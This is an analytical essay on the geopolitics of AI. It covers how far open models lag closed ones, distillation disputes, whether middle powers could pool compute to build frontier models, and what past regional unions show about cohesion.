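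For anything a model can do over the internet, such as translation or a cyberattack, *k* is close to zero, because a signal in a fibre-optic cable covers 20,000 kilometres in about a tenth of a second. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran, but the aircraft still had to travel there. In Boulding's terms, AI that supports armed force in this way raises *A* without changing *k*. If it raised the leader's strength from 100 to 120, the leader's reach in the example would grow from 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, but a country on the far side of an ocean would still be fairly safe from invasion.

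### How quickly rivals catch up

A rival can acquire a leader's AI capability by downloading a published model, imitating a closed one, stealing model files or working out the methods itself. The best evidence on copying comes from open-weight models. Researchers measure their lag by counting the months from when a closed model first performed as well as a given open model to the open model's release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for cyber skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

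| Estimate | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

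AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well in June 2026 as the best closed models from February. The other was a set of simulated networks that the model had to break into unaided, including one that involves a 32-step attack AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it comes from fewer tests. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real target might have. The open models cost less to run. A long attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

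The four-month lag understates how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months can be small while the gap in points is large because closed models improve in jumps and keep improving after an open model appears. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, but GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. Epoch's margins of error for the two April models overlap, so no single gap is very reliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different index, on which GLM-5.2 trailed an equally good closed model by 3.4 months and the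 best closed model by 9 points.

The tests may also understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may rent open models from outside providers that serve them badly. Interconnects points out that standard tests run every model in the same simple set-up, although developers train their models to work inside particular software. Taken together, these estimates support a lag of several months, perhaps approaching a year on some tasks.

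The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays the same. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress, so if that speed doubles, the same four-month lag means twice the gap. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Copying an AI model also protects a state against losing access to it. Britain planned its nuclear force around Skybolt, an American missile, until Washington cancelled it in 1962, and the prime minister had to ask President Kennedy for a replacement. A government that has downloaded an open model avoids that risk, but it can't count on the next version, because the developer may not publish it.

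### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the expensive experiments behind the stronger model for the price of the answers, though it still needs a decent model to start from and enough compute to train it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data included answers from those models.

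The balance of power depends largely on how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, a leader can widen its lead by restricting who may use its models. If followers progress mainly through their own research and published methods, the leader would lose customers by restricting access and barely widen its lead.

One piece of evidence is how far Kimi K3 trailed American models in the joint British and American cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged about 76% on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 was still the best open model so far. The article suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Distillation could have this effect if American developers block many requests for help with hacking, leaving fewer such answers to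 learn from. But the result would look the same if writing exploits took more compute than Chinese firms can spare. Stronger evidence would be a gap that widened each time a leader kept a model off the market and narrowed after the model went on sale.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". One of the article's four scenarios, "Chokepoint World", combines fast progress with a premium that is large partly because developers have learned to prevent distillation. A leader would then have the means and the motive to ration its best models. Middle powers would need to control something the leader could not do without, such as a link in the chip supply chain.

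### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks a lead of a few months in invention matters less than most governments suppose. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries before others can enter them. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding argues instead that long-run growth depends on how widely a country adopts "general-purpose technologies" such as electricity. These keep improving, have uses across the economy and work well with other inventions.

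Ding argues that a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise around it and find people who can apply it. By then, the inventor's head start has usually gone. The country with many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and industry gains most, even if the best scientists are elsewhere. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industry and overtook Britain. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms outside electronics put computers to wider use.

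The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) accept much of Ding's history but doubt that it is useful for prediction. Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will prove general-purpose. He adds that if power shifts begin decades before they become visible, few politicians will act on the theory. Wei and Solingen think Ding should specify which institutions are good at spreading technology before he looks at which countries succeeded. They also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold back adoption, and whether AI is a special case because it may speed up its own spread by replacing workers.

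Ding's own application of the theory is also open to dispute. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024) argued that China was worse at adopting AI than its research record suggested, partly because its firms had been slow to take up earlier digital technologies. China's lead in installing factory robots is evidence against this view, though a country can adopt robots quickly and office software slowly. More broadly, *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (Lee 2026) finds early signs that AI follows the historical pattern.

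If Ding is right, middle powers have less reason to panic about falling behind the frontier. An open model four months or even a year old would be good enough to start a reorganisation that takes ten years. Segal reports that the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are hoping for something like this. He doubts it will work if AI begins to speed up its own development, since followers might then never catch up.

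But Ding's theory is about economic strength, and coercion can work faster. A country can use a new hacking tool without reorganising its economy, and it needs the tool only for the few weeks when the other side has no defence. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair their networks. A state without access does not get this time. A six-month lead can therefore matter a great deal for national security even if it has little effect on national income.

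### Sea power or land power

AI resembles sea power in what its holder wants from other states. American developers want foreign customers, whom they can serve without occupying any country. Levy and Thompson found that great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. If this similarity is the one that matters, the same should hold for AI, and a larger lead would attract more partners because the leader would have a better product to offer.

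One weakness of the comparison is that other states' share in the benefits of AI depends much more on the leader's permission. A navy that keeps a sea route open protects merchant ships from every country, but the owner of a hosted model can serve one country and shut out its neighbour. The American order of June 2026 against foreign use of two Anthropic models showed that Washington will try to shut other countries out.

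Like land power, AI can reach far into other countries. Fleets had to stop at the coast, but hackers with AI can break into a ministry or a power company without leaving home, and the cost is falling. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Oceans don't protect against such attacks, so if David Blagden is right that geography made other states more tolerant of Britain and the United States, an AI leader should expect less tolerance than those two countries did.

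For now, AI gives a leader a way to strike distant countries, much as missiles do, but little ability to govern them. Hackers can spy on a government or cut off its electricity, but they can't collect its taxes or appoint its ministers. Conquest still takes soldiers, or machines that can do what soldiers do.

States will therefore probably respond unevenly. Japan buys American AI and relies on American troops, so it has reason to see the American lead much as it sees the American fleet. Iran expects to be a target, so it has reason to see the same lead as an army on its border. If China were ahead, the two countries would swap positions, but states would still be divided. A bloc of middle powers would consist mostly of the leader's customers, and fear of the leader alone would probably not hold it together. Its members are more likely to build their own defences separately. Winter-Levy describes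 governments trying many strategies, including national models, pooled resources and supply-chain leverage, while many have made no serious move. This looks more like the response to a sea power than to a land power, although governments that had misjudged the danger would behave the same way.

AI would be much more like land power if automated forces made it easy to occupy a country, or if AI threatened a rival's nuclear forces. Other states might then be willing to ally against the leader. But if AI growth compounds, the leader might become too strong to stop before they agreed that it was close to dominance.

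### What rivals cannot see

Satellites can photograph another country's data centres, much as they photograph missile silos, but the images don't show what its models can do. Segal notes that this is known mainly to the firms that build the models, so breakthroughs may surprise even their own government. Open models are the exception, because anyone can download and test them. If a bloc relied on open models, the leading state could measure the bloc's capability precisely while keeping its own unreleased models hidden.

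Governments have both underestimated and overestimated their rivals' hidden capabilities. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely get one in 1953. A decade later, American politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs in 1961 helped show that it had only a handful of long-range missiles.

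Outsiders can easily make the same errors with AI. They may underrate a leader that keeps its best model for internal use, or one whose models can do more than outside tests have shown. They may overrate a leader whose companies exaggerate to attract investors, or whose models do well in simulated attacks on undefended networks. By the time several governments have agreed on an estimate, a newer model may have made it obsolete.

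States find it harder to ally against a leading state when they cannot verify its capacity to attack, which is one component of threat in Stephen Walt's theory. Each government can choose the estimate that suits it, and those that would rather leave others to counter the leading state will choose a low one. A frightened government may choose a high one and start an arms race with a rival that was less capable than it looked.

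The leading state can't easily correct a rival that overestimates or underestimates its cyber capability. It would have to open its systems to inspection to prove that it has no dangerous capability. To prove that it has one, it would have to reveal the weakness it exploits, which the other side would then repair. By contrast, Theodore Roosevelt could send sixteen battleships around the world in 1907 to show what the United States had built without making them less effective.

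## Whether pooled resources can match the leader

A bloc of middle powers would start with well under a fifth of the world's AI compute, so it needs to get more out of its resources than its members could separately. Pooling saves money on training, because training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If ten countries of equal size train one model together, each pays a tenth of what it would pay to train that model alone. Countries save little by sharing the running of a model, because that cost rises with the number of users.

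The strongest case for pooling starts from this difference. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that a partnership of middle powers could build frontier models that no member could afford alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Another author is a member of ECFR, so the Oxford and ECFR proposals are not entirely independent. According to the memo, a country without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese suppliers or use AI sparingly and fall behind in industry and defence.

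The memo projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $480 million in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A group of rich countries could afford both. But these figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several in a year. The notes also cite much higher forecasts, including clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028, and repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method behind the figures is unreliable. Abecassis and colleagues think that pooled compute will probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up after that will probably take significantly more investment. The memo's case that a bloc could reach the frontier once is therefore decent, but its case that the bloc could stay there is much weaker.

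The proposed partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than its member states, because research teams need a critical mass. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. Sharing the results would be awkward, because AI developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy rather than patents, and each new member adds another place where secrets can leak.

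ECFR's capability club would be looser. The EU would sell other members access to its planned AI data centres and get access to theirs in return, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. Members would also work together to find cheaper routes to advanced AI and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. ECFR would leave regulation aside at first, since Japan and India prefer light rules.

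### Which assets add up

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the six G7 countries other than the United States together had 79,000 H100 equivalents of compute in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The dataset is incomplete, but the gap is too wide for the missing data to matter much. The American developer xAI had more than twice as many chips in one Memphis complex as those six countries had together.

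Pooling chips across countries works well for running models, because each data centre can serve its own users. It works less well for training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance links slow the exchange. Engineers can reduce this traffic, and the Oxford memo assumes that members will link some of their data centres, but it concedes that concentrated chips will keep an advantage. It also concedes that the chips would be American for now, so the bloc's stock could stop growing if Washington blocked exports.

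According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count covers the 100 most-cited people who listed machine learning as a field on Google Scholar, and it includes anyone who met either condition. A researcher who left India at twenty and now works for Google in California counts, and so would one from Russia, which is unlikely to join this bloc. Citations also favour people who did their main work years ago. The figure shows that much of the best-known talent has ties outside the two countries, but it is not an estimate of how many people would move. Those who did move would also have to work together, because ten separate national laboratories with fifty good researchers each would repeat many of one another's experiments.

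Pooling adds little ordinary text, because any developer can collect most of it from the public internet. It helps more with expert labelling, such as paying doctors to write and grade answers, because members would need to buy the work only once. Industrial data may be the members' most distinctive asset. Brookings cites data from Japanese factory floors, which competing companies could use for joint training without the raw records leaving their plants.

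Members' positions in the chip supply chain do not duplicate each other, since each member supplies a different input. But these positions belong to firms that depend on exports, and they become a joint asset only if the governments agree on when to restrict sales. A country can also build such a position without a bloc. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes concentrating on one segment of the supply chain until others cannot do without it as one of several paths for middle powers.

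National governments control most public money in Europe, so even money, which should be the easiest asset to pool, is hard to combine. Brookings notes that the EU needs unanimity to change its long-term budget, and that new sources of revenue also require ratification in every member state. The bloc's members are rich enough to pay for a large project, but they have not agreed on how to fund it.

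### What the frontier would cost

In June 2026, just after the American order that shut down two of Anthropic's models, Leicht (2026), a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* that a complete frontier developer would cost about $500 billion over four years. He calls the figures guesses that could be off by a lot, but they cover much that the Oxford projections leave out.

| Item | Cost over four years |
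|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Rented compute and public supercomputers until those open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Purchase of about half of the bloc's existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff, about 3,000 people | $65 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for early programming work | $3 billion |
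| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |

The estimate is far higher than the Oxford memo's because a training run is only part of the work. A developer also needs compute for experiments, for further training after the main run and for the AI agents that write much of its code. Staff are expensive because a new project can't offer shares that might soon be very valuable, so Leicht assumes it would have to pay in cash.

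Spending $500 billion over four years comes to $125 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks a coalition could recruit at short notice. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. That is less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that five American firms are expected to spend in 2026, according to Brookings, which concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach that level. Leicht thinks the comparison is misleading, because those firms need compute to serve billions of customers and a new project would have hardly any at first. This is a good point about the early years, but the project would later need customers to pay for staying at the frontier.

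Plenty of money does not guarantee a frontier model either. Leicht observes that xAI has been renting out compute to Anthropic, and Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers. Delay by governments also adds to the expense. If the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4 times every year, as the Oxford memo assumes, matching it costs 7 or 8% more with each month that passes. Leicht does not expect governments to try to match it.

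### What governments have funded

The EU's AI gigafactories are the largest joint project so far. The July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion in public money for as many as seven sites, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors. According to the Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU can give up to four medium-sized projects €100 million each in a first phase and €400 million each in a second, and up to three larger projects €200 million each and then €800 million each. The EU's share is therefore up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, which the participating countries are to match.

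The first-phase total probably explains why *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) described only about €1 billion of the headline €30 billion as committed. Most of the public money is to come from the EU budget period that starts in 2028, according to *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), an account of the tender by the German business portal Mittelstand Cafe. Even the full €30 billion would cover only about 7% of Leicht's project.

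According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a medium-sized site must eventually have three times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory (the EU's name for its existing, smaller centres) has today, and a larger site at least four times as many. If the benchmark is the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has 24,000 processors, all seven sites together would have roughly 580,000. That is about a fifth of what Leicht thinks a frontier developer needs, and the developer would have to share the sites with companies, universities and public authorities. According to Mittelstand Cafe, the tender also spreads the sites over at least seven member states, whereas the Oxford memo recommends a few core facilities.

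Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had expected four or five applicants, but 77 projects for 60 locations came forward. She called this a positive surprise. The response also suggests that many governments and regions want their own site. The German government has said that at least one must be in Germany.

Joint funding has been slow to arrange. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that member states asked for more time to organise money and contracts, and that medium-sized projects now have until February 2027. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* adds that some countries still had to find room in their budgets and get decisions from their parliaments. The larger projects first got three more weeks.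 El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December. Virkkunen hopes to start the projects within a year. Since the tender allows up to 18 months between contract and opening, the first site could open as late as 2029. The Oxford memo had assumed there would be five by 2027. The sites will also depend on American hardware, for which the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

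Europe has pooled computing successfully on a smaller scale. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER, which the EU and its members funded jointly, among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. Europe's second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, a year later than projected in the Oxford memo.

Other joint projects are less advanced. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to raise public and private money for new approaches, with the backing of 30 leading researchers. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 with a declaration of intent, which does not by itself oblige either government to spend anything. Japan's Noetra project has firmer plans, with 44 investors and a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, but it is national. Brookings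 suggests that other countries could build a first joint venture around it.

### Who would pay

Governments may hold back from a joint project even if they all want it to succeed. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated an alliance's defence as a public good: protecting one member does not reduce the protection of another, and nobody can exclude a member that pays little. Each government stops paying when another dollar would bring its own country less than a dollar's worth of benefit, ignoring the benefit to its allies. The largest member has the most to protect, so it goes on paying after the others have stopped. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in NATO in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

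Suppose three states with 60%, 30% and 10% of their bloc's combined economy plan a joint AI project. A member with a share *s* of the economy values the next dollar spent at 100*s*/*G* dollars, where *G* is the number of billions of dollars already spent. The value falls as *G* rises because early spending helps most. The largest member keeps paying until spending reaches $60 billion, when the next dollar is worth one dollar to it. At that point, another dollar is worth 50 cents to the middle member and about 17 cents to the smallest, so neither pays anything.

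| Member's share of the economy | Pays if each decides alone | Pays in proportion to its economy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 30% | 0 | $30 billion |
| 10% | 0 | $10 billion |
| Whole project | $60 billion | $100 billion |

Without an agreement, the member with 60% of the economy pays the full cost. The project is also too small, since at $60 billion another dollar would still be worth $1.67 to the three members together. The best size for the bloc is $100 billion, but the middle member would have to pay $30 billion for an improvement worth only about $15 billion to it, so it prefers to let the largest member pay. The example understates what smaller members might pay. In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller model they may pay something, though less than their proportional share.

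Unlike with defence, the owner of a hosted AI model can refuse access to countries that do not pay. A small member then has to weigh its contribution against the full value of access, rather than the slight improvement its own money would bring. Brookings proposes a rule of this kind, giving members rights to shared models and infrastructure in return for money, technology, energy, data or purchasing commitments. ECFR's plan to sell access to the gigafactories follows the same principle.

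Whether the rule works depends on how good a model a country can get for free. Suppose the best free model is as good as one from a project costing $*A* billion. In the example, joining the $100 billion project is then worth $100*s* × ln(100/*A*) billion to a member, whose proportional contribution is $100*s* billion. Whatever its size, a member gains by joining only if ln(100/*A*) is greater than 1, which means that *A* must be below about 37. A free open-weight model as good as one from a $37 billion project can therefore break up a pooling agreement that would otherwise hold together by refusing access to non-payers.

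Refusing access also cannot stop outsiders from sharing in some of the benefits. If a joint model forces American firms to lower their prices, customers everywhere gain. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that members contribute more when their spending also brings them private benefits. A local data centre is one such benefit, which helps explain the rivalry over gigafactory sites. Spreading the sites loses some economies of scale, but governments might not pay at all for a giant facility in another country.

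### Aiming below parity

Brookings' test of success is whether a country can change suppliers or keep essential systems running if one supplier withdraws, which does not require the best model in the world. Members would pool resources for work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where it matters who operates the system and under which country's law. Chinese suppliers might be cheaper, but regulators may not accept them regardless of price.

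Much of the money would come from public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. A binding promise to buy would help companies borrow before they have a product, as early orders did for Airbus. International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though Brookings thinks governments could use the security exceptions more. Brookings estimates that even its programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says the most plausible public instruments can provide only tens of billions.

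Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes a still narrower proposal, that a coalition pay for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests small groupings such as India, France and Japan, which could threaten to switch to open models if Washington restricted access. The shared model would make that threat more credible, but countries that had not paid for it could download it too, so the largest member would probably pay most of the cost.

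Leicht objects that a model some months behind the frontier solves the wrong problem. If the leader withholds its best systems and they prove decisive, the second-best model will not protect anyone. If the leader keeps selling, countries would do better to buy from it and spend their money on adoption. This argument is persuasive for the two extremes, but many cases fall between them. During the shutdown of June 2026, a hospital or a bank that had built its systems around one of Anthropic's two models needed an adequate substitute, and a slightly older model could have served. Such a model would be much less help to a government facing cyberattacks that only the newest models can detect.

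### When pooling pays

The four scenarios in Winter-Levy are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. They differ in whether progress is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium is large or small. These two variables also largely determine whether a joint frontier model is worth its price.

| | Small gap between the best and cheap models | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
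| Slow progress | Little reason to build. Cheap models are good enough, and members do better to buy and adopt them | The best case for pooling. The model is worth having, the bloc has time to build it, and non-payers have no good substitute |
| Fast progress | A joint model soon goes out of date, and free ones replace it. Speed of adoption matters more | The need is greatest, but so are the cost and the leader's reason to obstruct the project |

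The combination most favourable to pooling may be unlikely. Winter-Levy points out that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are not independent. If progress comes mainly from more compute, it may be fast and also favour the leading country, so a large gap would tend to come with fast progress, as in Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy thinks a strong position in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, unlike a joint frontier model.

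Open models currently trail the best closed ones by months, so the gap looks small for many uses, but it could grow before the first gigafactory opens. A bloc therefore has to commit its money before it knows whether the gap will grow. Abecassis and colleagues argue that little of the money would be lost if the project fell short of the frontier, since members would still have data centres, trained people and useful datasets. That argument is good for the parts of the project that members could use anyway, but much weaker for Leicht's $500 billion, most of which would be spent on chips that newer ones would soon outclass.

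## What regional unions and joint projects show about cohesion

Governments have tried to pool coal, armies, railways and fighter jets, with mixed results. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has held together since 1954. A plan for a common European army collapsed that year, and the army was never formed. Political scientists have several theories of why some unions last, most of them developed to explain Western Europe. The theories disagree about what a group of middle powers would need to stay together.

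### Why states unite

Ernst Haas argued in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the first European community, that cooperation in one sector creates pressure for cooperation in the next. A common market in coal works badly if national railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so governments that have agreed on coal soon have to discuss freight rates. Companies and trade unions start lobbying the new joint authority instead of their own ministries, and they come to want it to succeed. Haas called this "spillover". If he was right, an AI bloc could begin with something modest, such as shared computing time, and its members could expect further cooperation to follow.

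Andrew Moravcsik thinks governments stay in charge throughout European integration. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), he explained the main European treaties as bargains between governments that mostly wanted economic gains for their own producers. He argued that the government that needs a deal least gets the best terms, and that joint institutions exist mainly to stop members from breaking their agreements.

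In *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999), Walter Mattli argued that integration succeeds if firms expect large gains from it and if the region has one undisputed leading state that guides common rules and compensates members that lose out. Prussia played this role in the nineteenth-century German customs union, where it gave smaller states a generous share of the revenue.

Other scholars see danger as the main reason states unite. William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that politicians give up their independence to a federation only because of a military or diplomatic threat or opportunity. Rosato (2010), in *Europe United*, applied balance-of-power theory to the European Community and argued that France and West Germany created it to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. Parent (2011), in *Uniting States*, studied countries that merged completely and called such unions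 "balancing coalitions of last resort". He argued that they require a threat that is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz (2019), *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*). The last condition is demanding, because a danger that frightens only one member gives the others little reason to give anything up.

The table compares six attempts at union on the points that these theories emphasise.

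| Union | Threat | Leading member | What members pooled | Leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952–2002 | Soviet Union; German revival | None undisputed | Control of coal and steel markets | No exit clause in a fifty-year treaty | Ran its full term and led to the EU |
| European Defence Community, signed 1952 | The same | None undisputed | Armies | No exit clause in a fifty-year treaty | French parliament rejected it in 1954 |
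| United Arab Republic, 1958–61 | Communists inside Syria; Israel | Egypt | The whole state | No legal way out | Syria left after a coup |
| East African Community, 1967–77 | None in common | Kenya, in industry | Railways, ports, airline, post, customs | Easy, since each state could seize what was on its soil | Collapsed; members refounded it in 2000 |
| Gulf Cooperation Council, since 1981 | Iran, though members disagree how much | Saudi Arabia | Customs rules and a small joint force | Easy | Survives, despite the blockade of a member in 2017–21 |
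| ASEAN, since 1967 | Communism at first | Indonesia, informally | Very little | Easy | Survives, with eleven members |

### Coal and steel against a European army

The two European plans make the best comparison, because the same six countries signed both within about a year, under the same Soviet threat. France proposed the coal and steel community in May 1950 and the joint army five months later. All six parliaments ratified the first treaty, but only four had ratified the second by August 1954, when the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to shelve it. By then Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the danger seemed less pressing than when France proposed the army. Ten years after the liberation of Paris, many deputies also could not accept German soldiers in uniform again or French soldiers under foreign command.

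This pair is awkward for a theory based on threat, since an army is more useful than a coal market against a Soviet invasion. Rosato answers that governments can set up defence institutions quickly in a crisis, whereas economic cooperation takes years and so could not wait. Moravcsik (2013), in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, calls this idea original but objects that Rosato cites no memo or statement by any leader who reasoned that way. Later events partly support Rosato, since West Germany joined NATO within nine months of the French vote, which gave Western Europe German troops without a European army. This was possible because the United States already guaranteed Western Europe's defence, and countries with a strong protector have less need to take risks on one another.

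Economic motives explain more of the coal and steel treaty. French steel mills depended on coal from the Ruhr, and Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, needed a secure supply. Moravcsik quotes the historian Alan Milward's remark that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan" (the Schuman Plan proposed the coal and steel community). But in Moravcsik's earlier research on fifteen cases of a government negotiating over Europe, geopolitical and related ideological aims had an important effect in seven and fundamentally changed the outcome in three.

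The next stage of European integration tested Haas's theory of spillover. In 1955 Monnet and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, deliberately pursued spillover. They wanted to continue sector by sector, with atomic power as a leading candidate and strong central institutions like those for coal and steel. In Moravcsik's account, German business leaders threatened to withdraw their support, and within hours Adenauer switched to a general customs union with weaker institutions, which became the European Economic Community. Cooperation did spread beyond coal and steel, but to the project that powerful producers wanted. Bargaining over a common farm policy took another twelve years and nearly broke up the Community more than once. By 1975 Haas himself was writing about the obsolescence of his theory.

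The end of the Cold War should have shown more clearly which explanation is right. Rosato's *Europe's Troubles* argued in 2011 that the Soviet collapse had removed the strategic reason even to preserve the economic community, and that the community was slowly fraying. Moravcsik replies that European governments kept integrating for two decades after 1989, when a theory of balancing predicts they would drift apart, and that Rosato himself has to explain this by prosperity. Since then Britain has left the EU, but more countries have adopted the euro. A union can evidently outlive the threat that helped to create it if its members benefit from it in other ways.

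Moravcsik is defending his own theory in this review. He checked several dozen of Rosato's citations and says that nearly half seriously misrepresented their sources, though he picked ones that looked suspicious. His objection to Rosato's method doesn't depend on the citation check. Rosato draws general conclusions from the first eight years of a process that had lasted 62, and throughout those eight years the Soviet threat was high and governments were integrating. Testing whether threat matters would require comparing those years with years when it was low.

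### A leader that takes too much

The United Arab Republic had the kind of undisputed leader Mattli describes, but it still failed. In December 1957 Syria's Baath Party announced that it was drafting a bill for union with Egypt. According to Country Studies' *United Arab Republic*, the party knew that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, would ban it along with every other party, but expected the ban to hurt the Communists most and hoped for a special role in the new state. Nasser did not want responsibility for a troubled country and agreed only after a Syrian delegation convinced him that the Communist danger was serious.

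Egypt had more than five times Syria's population, and nothing in the union limited what Nasser could do. Time's *Middle East* describes an influx of officious Egyptians into Syria, security police modeled on Egypt's, and Syrian officers who protested and were transferred to posts deep inside Egypt. In September 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and took the country out of the union, three and a half years after it began.

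Schwartz criticizes Parent for leaving this union out of his cases. Schwartz argues that its founders acted largely from fear of enemies at home and from personal ambition, which Parent's theory does not allow for. The case fits Steven David's argument about the leaders of fragile states. It also qualifies Mattli's condition. A leading member holds a union together if it pays for others' losses and accepts limits on its own power, but otherwise it becomes a danger that its partners want to escape.

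Saudi Arabia is a milder example. Six Arab monarchies founded the Gulf Cooperation Council in 1981, two years after the Iranian revolution. All six worried about Iran, but not equally. Qatar shares an enormous gas field with Iran and has always preferred to maintain relations with it. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, joined by Egypt, cut off relations with Qatar and closed its only land border, through which much of its food came. They made thirteen demands, including that Qatar reduce its ties with Iran, close a Turkish military base and shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

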